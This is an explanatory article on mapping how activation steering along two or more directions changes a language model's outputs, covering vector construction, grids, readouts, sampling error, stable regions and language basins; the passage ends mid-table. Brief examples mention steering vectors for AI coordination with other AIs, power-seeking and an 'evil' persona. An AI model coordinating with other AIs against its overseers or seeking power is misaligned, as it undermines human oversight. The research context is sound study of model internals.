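# Mapping how steering a language model along several directions changes its outputs

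## How a map of steering effects is made

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without changing its trained weights. The experimenter adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes between its input and its next word. Adding a vector for sycophancy makes the replies more flattering, and subtracting it makes them less so. To make a steering map from two such vectors, the experimenter varies the strength of both over a grid, measures the model's behaviour at every combination and colours the grid by the result. The map may have wide areas of one colour, where behaviour stays much the same as the strengths change, and borders where a small change in strength changes behaviour a lot.

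The shape of a map of steering effects depends both on the model's behaviour and on choices that the colours do not show: where the vectors came from, how long they are, what the experimenter measured and how many times.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, often a few thousand numbers long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain in their survey of methods for finding and altering mechanisms inside models, a layer has two main parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, so every token position has a running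 sum, the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

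Because the stream is a sum, later layers process a vector added at layer 13 in the same way as a layer's own output. For the addition to be meaningful, steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that some concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Moving an activation along the direction for honesty, for example, would make honesty more strongly present. The hypothesis does not require one neuron per concept. Zhang and colleagues describe superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

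### Three ways to get a direction

The commonest recipe is a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took questions with two possible answers, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy and one showing its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and recorded the activation at the letter. The steering vector is

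v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it.

The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, so the subject of the question cancels out, and averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the remaining noise. The contrast can also come from longer texts. The method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) uses a trait's name and description to generate prompts that bring the trait out or suppress it, then compares the activations in the two groups of responses. Anthropic checked the vectors by steering with them. When steered with the "evil" vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts.

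A difference of means captures every difference between the two groups, including unintended ones, so the label on a steering map's axis is a hypothesis about what the axis does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, built two vectors for each behavioural style, one from final responses and one from written rationales for acting that way. The vectors from responses were more likely to introduce side effects such as dismissiveness. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, found refusal-related components in a vector they had made from unsafe and safe answers, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour.

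Principal component analysis suits cases with no obvious pair of opposites. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role to get one vector per role. Between 4 and 19 of these directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The first direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default assistant character was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

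The components are perpendicular by construction, which makes them convenient axes for a map, but nobody chooses their meaning in advance. Lu and colleagues had to infer it from the roles at either end of each component. The third component in Gemma 2 sorted the roles quite differently from the third component in the other two models. For their steering experiments, Lu and colleagues instead used a difference of means between the default assistant and the average role, because the first component might not capture the same contrast in another model.

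Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions in bulk. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock:

x ≈ b + f1 w1 + f2 w2 + ...

Here b is a constant vector, each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the activation x. Nearly all the strengths are zero. To steer with a feature, the experimenter adds its w to the activation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 features. This method doesn't require contrasting texts, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually from the passages in which it is strongest. Steering with the feature may have a different effect from the one those passages suggest.

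### Adding several vectors at once

Joint steering adds all the chosen vectors in the same run:

h' = h + c1 v1 + c2 v2 + ...

In this formula, h is the activation, each v is a steering vector, and each c is a coefficient that sets the strength and sign of the steering. In a map of two directions, c1 and c2 vary and everything else stays fixed, including the layer and the tokens where the vectors are added.

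Experimenters generally test different layers to choose where to steer. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer of Llama 2 with coefficients of −1 and 1, and found the largest effect around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. However, Liu and colleagues found early layers that seemed very steerable only because steering in one direction ruined the text. They therefore searched for the layer and coefficient range together, and kept a range only if unreadable answers stayed below 1% throughout it.

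Papers differ in the token positions at which they add the steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues added it only after the end of the user's prompt, so it did not affect how the model processed the prompt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen and Liu and colleagues added theirs at every position, including the prompt. Two maps made with the same vectors and coefficients could differ because of this choice alone.

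Steering vectors also differ in length. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared the difference-of-means vectors for several personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B and found that at one layer the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If these vectors were added with equal coefficients, the longest would dominate the sum. Researchers usually normalise each vector by dividing it by its length, so that its coefficient is the distance it moves the activations.

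Whether a steering distance is long depends on the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured average activation lengths of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. A coefficient of 10 is therefore more than a quarter of the average activation length in Llama but less than a hundredth in Qwen. Lu and colleagues and Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling their vectors to the average activation length. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start from the distance between the two means and rescale each axis so that −1 and 1 mark the ends of the range in which the trait score rises, which makes the axes easier to compare by effect but no longer comparable by distance.

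Angles between the vectors matter too. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine k, the joint push has length

√(c1² + c2² + 2k c1 c2).

Ogasawara and colleagues found a cosine of 0.87 between a vector for coordinating with other AIs and one for seeking power. If both vectors have length 1, the cell (1, 1) is 1.93 from the unsteered activation, while (1, −1) is only 0.51 away. The square map therefore covers a thin diamond in activation space.

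One repair is to make the second vector perpendicular to the first by subtracting the part they share (v2' = v2 − k v1). At a cosine of 0.87, this removes half the length of v2. The result is power-seeking with the coordination part taken out, which may not be a concept the model uses. Ogasawara and colleagues keep both original directions, calculate an activation's coordinates along them, and set those coordinates to target values instead of adding a fixed amount as in ordinary steering. On a grid of 17 coordination strengths by 9 power strengths, this reduced the average spread in the coordination score caused by changing the power setting from 1.24 to 0.68. Much of the interference remained. The layers after the steered one are nonlinear, so they can still make perpendicular pushes interact.

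### From vectors to a picture

After choosing the vectors, the experimenter sets a range and a spacing for each coefficient, which is easier after a pilot run. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a search over coefficients from 1 to 20 in which the trait score rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the text's coherence fell across the whole range. A narrow range would miss the decline, and a very wide one would produce gibberish in most cells. Careful experimenters therefore measure coherence as well as the trait, and sometimes steer in random directions as a control.

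The experimenter then runs the model in every cell, including (0, 0), where there is no steering. Every cell should use the same prompts, because otherwise a difference between cells might come only from the prompts. The experimenter reduces the results in each cell to one number, the readout, and draws a heat map with c1 along one side, c2 along the other and colour showing the readout.

The way a map is drawn can also mislead. Plotting software that blends neighbouring colours draws smooth contours between points where the model was actually run, and a palette with only a few colours can make a gradual change look like sharp bands. Drawing each grid cell as a plain square is safer. Mapping a third coefficient requires either a stack of these maps or a single slice through the three-dimensional grid.

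### Three kinds of readout

The output measure that takes the least compute is a next-token probability. If the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", or for the letter of an answer, the experimenter can read the probability of that token from one pass per prompt, without random sampling. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the probability of the behaviour-matching answer over 50 questions that they had not used to make the vector. Ogasawara and colleagues preferred the average difference between the two answers' logits to the percentage of questions on which the matching answer was more likely. The difference between two logits is also the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If steering changes this difference from −5 to −1, the percentage stays the same because the matching answer is still less likely. To avoid singling out one token, an experimenter can use a statistical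 distance to compare the whole distributions of neighbouring cells.

A single token shows little of a model's behaviour, so many experimenters let the model write and then score samples of the text. The scorer may be a program that looks for particular words or, very often, another language model. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to rate each response from 0 to 100 for a trait and to extract the decision it contains, such as the number of dollars shared in a bargaining game. Experimenters must also decide how to count unreadable responses. Liu and colleagues include them in the total, so if 8 answers out of 20 choose option A, 2 choose B and 10 are nonsense, the rate for A is 40%. Excluding the nonsense would raise the rate to 80%, and the map would show strong control in a region where half the answers were unreadable.

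The measured effect of steering can differ between answer-token probabilities and written text. When Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the sycophancy vector multiplied by −1, 0 and 1, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered it. But when GPT-4 rated free-form answers, adding the vector raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating for every behaviour they tested, including sycophancy. A steering map of sycophancy in that model would therefore look nearly flat if it plotted answer probabilities and sloped if it plotted GPT-4's ratings.

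The remaining kind of readout stays inside the network and ignores the text altogether. The experimenter nudges the activation in a cell by a small vector e, and measures how far the nudge moves the activation at some later layer. If g stands for the computation between the two layers, the sensitivity is

|g(h' + e) − g(h')| / |e|,

where the bars denote length. An area of low values is a stable region, and a ridge of high values marks a transition. This needs neither a question with fixed answers nor a judge, but a large internal change need not alter a single word of the output.

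A related internal measure tracks how far steering moves the residual stream along a direction whose meaning is already known. *Many Are My Names* (2026) does this at each later layer, using an axis that runs from the assistant to other personas. A steering vector partly aligned with that axis moves the stream along it by simple addition, even if the layers in between contribute nothing. The paper therefore uses random SAE features to estimate how much movement the angle between the vector and the axis would produce on its own.

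### A toy map

A small invented example shows what a readout does to the look of a map. Suppose that a model shows either behaviour A or behaviour B, and that the log-odds of B are

L = −4 + 2c1 + c2.

The probability of B is then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). Without steering, L is −4 and p is 0.02. One unit of the first vector raises p to 0.12, and two units raise it to 0.50. Adding one unit of the second vector to those two units raises p to 0.73.

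| Probability of B | c1 = 0 | c1 = 1 | c1 = 2 | c1 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2 = 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| c2 = 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| c2 = 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Behaviour A is more likely at the lower left and B at the upper right. The border, where p is one half, is the straight line 2c1 + c2 = 4. It slants because the first vector has twice the effect of the second per unit. If the vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the shortest push that reaches the border combines 1.6 units of the first with 0.8 units of the second and has length 1.79. It takes 2 units to reach the border with the first vector alone, or 4 with the second alone.

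The rate at which p changes with c1 is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 on the border and about 0.04 at the unsteered cell, so the border stands out on a heat map of probabilities. It would not stand out on a heat map of L made from the same runs, because L has the same slope everywhere. A sharp border in a map of probabilities therefore does not prove that there is a sudden switch inside the model, because converting log-odds to probability is enough to produce one. Doubling the length of both vectors would also halve the width of the border, measured in coefficients, without any change in the model.

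The straight-line rule for L has some support. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) derives it for a single vector from the linear representation hypothesis. Under this rule, steering with strength m shifts the log-odds of a concept by a constant times m, whatever the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of answers that matched a persona followed the S-shaped curve this implies, for strengths between about −3 and 3 on some personas and −1.5 and 1.5 on others. Beyond a certain strength, the rule failed and the model's answers drifted towards chance. The toy map also assumes that the shifts from two vectors add up, which needs testing in a real model by steering with both at once.

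### Cost and sampling error

A fine grid requires many generations. With 21 values of each of two coefficients, from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.2, the grid has 441 cells. At 8 prompts and 12 samples per prompt, that means 441 × 8 × 12 = 42,336 generations. If each is 256 tokens long, the length that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used for Qwen and Gemma, the total is nearly 11 million tokens, not counting any judging. A third direction with 21 values raises the number of generations to 889,056. With a next-token probability as the readout, the two-direction map would take only 3,528 passes through the model, which explains why the finest grids tend to use readouts that don't require generated text.

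Saving on samples has its own price. If a behaviour has true probability p in some cell, the rate observed in n independent samples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 12 samples at p = 0.5, the standard error of a cell's estimate is 0.14. The error is largest when p is near 0.5, so the map is noisiest along the border, where the experimenter wants to see clearly. In the toy map, one step of 0.2 in c1 across the border changes p by 0.10, while the difference between two cells with 12 samples each has a standard error of 0.20. A map from a single prompt would therefore show a ragged border even though the true one is straight. Pooling all 8 prompts gives 96 samples per cell and reduces the error of the difference to about 0.07, which is small enough for the slope to begin to show. Halving that error would take four times as many generations. Even with more samples, the pooled estimate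 would describe only those 8 prompts, and other prompts might put the border somewhere else.

Far from the border, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero if none of 12 samples shows the behaviour. The Wilson interval, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use for their rates, handles this case better and runs from 0 to 24%. A corner that looks empty on a thinly sampled map may therefore have the behaviour in one reply out of five. When samples are limited, it is sensible to run a coarse grid first, then put most of the remaining samples into the cells near the apparent border and the rest into the corners that look empty.

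## Coloured slices through three activations

An internal readout has no sampling error, because the model computes the same activations each time it runs on a given prompt. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used this kind of readout to map open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It was an early study, and they called their experiments preliminary in a workshop version. They took the activations that three real prompts produce, chose further points on the plane through all three, and coloured each point according to the output that the rest of the model computed from it. The maps have no axes for named behaviours such as sycophancy.

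### Building and colouring a slice

The three activations, A, B and C, come from the output of the first layer at the last token of each prompt. Any other point on the plane is synthetic, and the formula for it is

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P).

P is the orthogonal projection of C onto the line through A and B, the point on that line closest to C. Both α and β run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the slice extends a little beyond the real activations. A lies at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C somewhere on the line β = 1. If the three activations are equally far apart, C lies at (0.5, 1).

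This is the joint steering formula with different letters. A is the unsteered activation, B − A and C − P are the steering vectors, and α and β are their coefficients. Subtracting P makes the two vectors perpendicular, so the square map covers a rectangle of activation space. The two axes still have different scales, since one unit of α is the distance from A to B and one unit of β is the distance from C to the line AB.

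To colour a point, Janiak and colleagues substituted X for the last token's activation and ran the remaining layers. Write F_A(X) for the residual stream after the last layer when X replaces the activation in A's prompt. The first of three distances is

d_A = |F_A(A) − F_A(X)|,

and d_B and d_C are the same with the other two prompts. Each distance then becomes a colour:

red = 1 − d_A / (largest d_A in the slice),

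with green for B and blue for C. Suppose that the largest value of every distance is 100, and that at some point the three distances are 10, 80 and 60. The point gets red 0.9, green 0.2 and blue 0.4, which is crimson. A neighbour with distances of 12, 79 and 61 looks almost the same, while one with 70, 15 and 60 is green.

All three distances therefore hardly change within a patch of solid colour, which Janiak and colleagues call a stable region. At a sharp border, at least one distance changes quickly. The outputs in a dark patch are unlike any of the three references.

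Two different outputs can be the same distance from each of the three references, so one solid patch may contain more than one region. The largest distances vary between slices, so the same shade can represent different distances in different slices. Each point's colour also combines three runs, in which the model processes X after the earlier words of A's prompt for red, B's for green and C's for blue.

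### One line across the slice

Slices are easy to look at but hard to average, so most of the paper's measurements follow a single line from A to B. Janiak and colleagues took 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1 and measured

d(α) = |F_A(A) − F_A(A + α(B − A))|.

They then plotted the relative distance d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the rest of the model were linear, the plot would be a straight line with slope 1, so the measure doesn't create a jump by itself. Some other measures do, including KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. When Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) used it in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, it gave a step-like curve even when they changed the activation just before the conversion to logits, with no layers left that could have produced a step.

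Janiak and colleagues began with hand-picked prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. One dissimilar pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". Its distance curve stayed nearly flat, jumped, and was nearly flat again. The curve was close to straight for a pair of similar prompts, which described a cloud of "mist" or "dust" coming from an old book. They concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one. For the dissimilar pairs, they also plotted the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions. This difference followed much the same course as the distance, so the jump coincided with a change in the model's prediction.

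For a larger test, they sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and recorded the maximum slope of each relative-distance curve. A curve that rises at a constant rate has a maximum slope of 1. A maximum slope of 10 means that the output changes, at its fastest, ten times as fast as its average over the whole line. A smooth S-shaped curve that steep makes most of its rise within about a tenth of the line. The rescaling of activations inside the model cannot explain such values. It speeds up the change in the middle of the path, where a straight line between two activations passes closer to the origin, but for perpendicular activations of equal length this effect alone would give a maximum slope of only about 1.3.

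The evidence that the regions follow meaning is weaker. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs above 10 had different ones. Janiak and colleagues count this as support for a link with semantic similarity. But one of their pairs with a nearly straight curve is "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which have little in common besides "the". After only one layer, the activation probably still depends mainly on the token at that position, so many of the regions may separate tokens more than meanings. The mist and dust pair is some evidence that token identity isn't the whole explanation.

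When the two passages are unrelated, d(1), at the far end of the curve, does not compare the model's normal outputs for A and B. At α = 1 the model has B's last activation but still has A's earlier words as context.

### Size, training and polytopes

The median curve became steeper with size in both model families that Janiak and colleagues compared, OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). The median of the pairs' maximum slopes also rose with size. Each pair's maximum slope does not depend on where its jump falls, so the median curve did not steepen only because different pairs jumped at closer values of α.

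OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B differ in depth as well as size, with 32 and 16 layers respectively, and later work found that jumps get sharper with every layer between the change and the measurement. The two larger Qwen2 models both have 28 layers, so comparing them is a cleaner test of the effect of size.

Training had a similar effect. In randomly initialised OLMo models the curves were close to straight, and they became steeper as training went on. The steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model. The coloured slices of OLMo-7B went from a smooth blend of red, green and blue to solid patches with increasingly sharp borders. Existing borders could be sharpening, or new regions could be forming. The slices show clear examples of sharpening, and in a few of them regions may also be splitting in two.

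Janiak and colleagues compared their stable regions with polytopes, an older way of dividing up a network's activation space. In a network whose neurons switch on and off at a threshold, a polytope is a set of inputs for which the same neurons are on. The network is exactly linear inside each polytope, and crossing a boundary flips a neuron. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output usually made one jump along the line between two prompts, even though hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (the parts of the feed-forward block that let signals through or hold them back) had opposite signs at the two ends. If every boundary mattered equally, the output would have made a long series of small bends instead. The gate count is a low estimate of the boundaries crossed, since it covers one layer and misses any gate that flips and flips back. The comparison is limited to crossings along a line, and nobody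 has measured the volume of a stable region or counted how many a model has.

The paper also reports similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", which it doesn't explain. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later used Gemma-2-9B as the main model in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* and found that it did resist small changes to its activations. They made the changes at a different layer and by rotation instead of along a straight line, so the two results need not conflict.

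### Where the flat areas arise

Researchers also call the flat parts of these curves activation plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced them through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They moved the last token's activation from one prompt's value to another's along an arc, which keeps it from becoming unusually short midway, and recorded the relative distance at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the jump between them. When they kept the same number of layers between the change and the measurement, a jump appeared wherever they started, though early layers sharpened it more than late ones.

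To find which part of a layer was responsible for the plateaus, they froze one kind of block at a time, replacing its output at every step with the average over all steps. Freezing the attention blocks changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely. This is good causal evidence that the feed-forward blocks were responsible in that model, because freezing them removed only the variation in their output along the path and kept the average.

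Normalisation, the rescaling step before each block, was another possible cause of the jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the test on a version of GPT-2 Large without it and got almost identical curves. However, that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 and was trained further after the removal, so it could have learned a substitute. They also measured how strongly each feed-forward block's output responds to small changes in its input. This sensitivity peaked at the jump, and so did the number of neurons crossing zero per unit of distance. The polytope boundaries that Janiak and colleagues counted are therefore denser near the border of a stable region, though only moderately.

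### Whether the borders follow features

A theory of superposition could explain the plateaus. Because the features' directions are not exactly perpendicular, each active feature leaks slightly into the others. To compute reliably, later layers would need to suppress small amounts of a feature as noise and respond to large ones. Real activations should then sit in flat areas, and a push along a true feature should move an activation out of its flat area at a shorter distance than a push spread over many features.

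Heimersheim had tested both predictions in GPT-2 small before the coloured slices appeared, and reported the results in Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). When he rotated a real activation in a random direction, the output barely changed until about 40 degrees. The output changed immediately when he started from random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. It also changed sooner when he pushed an activation towards another real one than when he pushed it in a random direction. He later lost confidence in this result because Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* introduced a better baseline, which he thought might explain much of the difference.

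Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether an activation built from SAE features behaves like a real one. They encoded a real GPT-2 small activation with an SAE, replaced its active features with others, and added up the new features. In one version, the replacements matched the originals only in how often they are active. In a "structured" version, they also matched the angles between the strongest feature and the rest. They then moved 1,000 activations of each kind towards random points and recorded when the final-layer distance passed a fixed threshold. The final layer changed least around real activations. It changed at least as much around structured activations as around random points, and more around those matched only on how often their features are active.

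The structured activations resembled real ones more closely when used as targets. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed real activations towards them in steps of 0.5, the steepest change came after 43 steps on average, compared with 41 towards other real activations and 52 towards random points. Much of this advantage arose because the structured targets lay closer to the starting points than the targets matched on rarity alone. When the team instead divided each path into 100 equal parts, even features picked at random matched real activations more closely than the structured set did. The plateau result is therefore stronger, and it means that adding up plausible SAE features doesn't reproduce what surrounds a real activation. The word "plateau" can mislead, however, because the same curves rose in a straight line before the jump, with slopes that varied from case to case.

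Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made the most direct test of whether borders follow features, and it uses two directions at once. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and noted the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. The threshold was half the largest response that the weaker of the two directions could produce alone. They took the median response over 30 short prompts. The points where the response crosses the threshold form a border, to which they fitted the curve

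x^p + y^p = 1.

Here x and y are the components of the push along the two directions, each divided by the push that reaches the threshold in that direction alone. If p is 2, the border is a circle in these units, and a mixture needs a push of the same length as a single direction does. If p is above 2, the border bulges towards a square, and an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a single direction does. The last column of the table applies that formula to the mean exponents in Gemma-2-9B.

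| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Frequently active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Average difference of randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

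The MELBO method searches for vectors with a large effect on later layers, without using labelled examples. The ordering fits the theory, and the result for concept directions also held in five other models. As the team gradually turned those directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell in the same way, so the effect in the real models may be larger than measured because the directions are imperfect.

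The measured effect is small, though. A border between two concept directions is very nearly an ellipse, and few steering maps are fine enough to detect a 6% bulge. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might reflect another kind of learned robustness. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with a high exponent p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent alone cannot identify a feature.

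Heimersheim is an author of all these plateau studies, so outside confirmation is valuable. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) redrew three-activation maps on a sphere and found barriers between natural activations but not between synthetic ones.

### From slices to steering

In a slice through three activations, the axis B − A contains everything that differs between two particular activations, whereas each axis in a map of steering strengths represents one chosen concept. So a border halfway between "very" and "in" doesn't show how much steering it takes to make a model refuse a request.

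Janiak and colleagues also changed a single token position after the first layer, whereas steering usually acts on many positions in a middle layer. Borders are likely to be softer in a middle layer, since fewer layers remain to sharpen them. When Janiak and colleagues made the substitution after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle.

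None of the slices involved written text, and even a small change in the final activation may change which token is most likely if two were nearly tied. Distance from A is also a poor guide to what lies between A and B. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) fed models blends of two tokens' input vectors and found that the models treated some blends as meaning something distinct from either token. If this happened partway along a line between two activations, d(α) would show only that the output had moved away from A.

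## A plane spanned by two language directions

The axes of a slice through three prompts are whatever happens to separate those prompts. Finlayson and colleagues instead drew maps with steering vectors as axes, one leading from English to Chinese and the other from English to Greek. The maps contain three areas, one for each language, that the next few layers compress. They call these areas basins and propose that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another.

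### A circle through an activation

The probe starts from an activation x and a direction u, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to x. Together they define a circle around the origin of activation space:

γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

Here |x| is the length of x, and x̂ is x divided by that length. At θ = 0, the point on the circle is the activation x. As θ grows, the point turns towards u, reaching the direction of u at 90° and −x at 180°. If x has length 10, the point at 30° has a component of 8.7 along x and 5 along u, and its length is still 10.

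Finlayson and colleagues pass every point on the circle through a block f of one or more layers, which turns the circle into another closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They then calculate the curve's speed, |dη/dθ|, which is how far the output moves per unit of angle. Where the speed is low, neighbouring points end up close together. A basin is a dip in the speed, and a barrier is a peak between two dips. Because basins are defined by relative speed, the layers may stretch the circle even inside a basin, but less than they do elsewhere.

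Adding a second perpendicular direction turns the circle into a sphere, which gives a two-dimensional map. The map shows expansion, which is how much the area of a tiny patch of the sphere changes as it passes through the block. If a small step in one direction moves the output by a vector a, and an equal step in the other moves it by b, the patch's output area is |a||b| sin φ, where φ is the angle between a and b. The heat maps use a logarithmic scale, with dark for low expansion and light for high. A patch that the layers stretch threefold one way and squeeze to a third the other way keeps its area, so the darkest point on a map need not be where the output changes most slowly along either axis.

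The team had first tried straight lines, but at their far ends a map would look featureless whatever the model had learned. Because the model rescales the activation before each block, what a layer adds depends mostly on the activation's direction. Far out on a straight line, that direction hardly changes, so the layers add nearly the same vector c at every point and f(x) approaches x + c. On a sphere, the length stays constant and only the direction varies.

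The drawback is that ordinary steering doesn't follow a sphere. For a steering vector perpendicular to the activation, a straight push of length |x| tan θ gives the same direction as a turn of θ. A turn of 30° therefore corresponds to a push of 0.58|x|, which leaves the activation 15% longer than the probe assumes, and no straight push matches a turn of 90°. (Some methods do steer by rotation, such as Angular Steering, which according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) turns the activation inside a fixed plane.)

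### The three-language map

For the language map, Finlayson and colleagues averaged the layer-16 activations of Llama 3.1 8B over Wikipedia documents in English, Chinese and Greek. They subtracted the English average from each of the other two to get two steering vectors, and made the vectors perpendicular. They drew a sphere through an activation, with the two vectors as its directions, and measured the expansion across layers 16 to 19. They show six maps, for activations from two documents in each language.

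All six maps have three dark areas in a similar arrangement, and each activation lies in the area for its own language, so a viewer can tell from the map alone which language the document was in. In the slices of Janiak and colleagues, colour identifies the region. Here all the areas are dark, so the labels come from where the known activations fall.

English has by far the largest basin. Chinese and Greek share the remaining space, and the barriers form a T, as if the layers separated English from everything else and then split the rest. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a hint that the model arranges languages in a hierarchy with English at the top. Starting both vectors at English cannot explain the pattern by itself, because the difference between the vectors is the Greek-to-Chinese direction, so starting from any of the three averages would give the same plane.

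A 2024 study of Llama 2 by Wendler and colleagues, as summarised in *LangFIR* (2026), gives the hierarchy some support. In Llama 2, which was also trained mostly on English, the middle layers moved text into a space of concepts aligned with English, and the later layers moved it towards the target language. But *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that multilingual models develop shared middle-layer representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in training. The big basin could therefore belong partly to a shared space that English text falls into, rather than to English itself. Drawing the same map for a model trained mainly on Chinese would help to distinguish these explanations. A region's area in one two-dimensional slice is also weak evidence of its size in a space with thousands of dimensions.

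### From basins to output tokens

Expansion is measured inside the model, so the map does not show what the model would write at each point. Finlayson and colleagues checked the output along the English–Chinese axis. They turned English and Chinese activations along that direction and recorded the script of the most probable next token. The speed curves had two dips, one where the tokens were English and one where they were Chinese.

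The most probable token always changes abruptly, even when the probabilities change smoothly, so a sudden switch of script would prove little by itself. The position of the switch is the relevant evidence. Although the team measured the barrier over layers 16 to 19 of a 32-layer model, it separated the points where the output was English from those where it was Chinese. They did not check this for Greek, so the link between the third basin and the output is an extrapolation.

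These results suggest that a weak push leaves the activation in its original basin and later layers shrink the change it made, which would explain why lightly steered text stays fluent. A push over the barrier would change the behaviour, and a very long one would overshoot the new basin. Activations start at different distances from the barrier, so any fixed strength would be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others.

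To test this, Finlayson and colleagues chose the strength separately for each token. Their method finds the dip that contains the activation, then searches along the English–Chinese direction for the deepest other dip. It sets the strength to move the activation to that dip's lowest point, up to a maximum strength. If the only other dip lies in the opposite direction, which often means that the output is already Chinese, the method applies no steering. If there is no other dip in either direction, it uses a fixed strength, as it did for fewer than 0.5% of tokens. They call the method parameter-free, although someone has to choose the maximum and the fixed strength.

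They compared it with the plain difference of averages ("untuned"), with the single strength that worked best on 1,000 English Wikipedia activations ("tuned"), and with an oracle that picks the strength for each token by looking at the resulting output. The tests used 10,000 other tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the most probable next token was Chinese or belonged to another language. The rest were neutral tokens, such as punctuation.

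| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb | Other language, Wikipedia | Other language, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2 | 58.6 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
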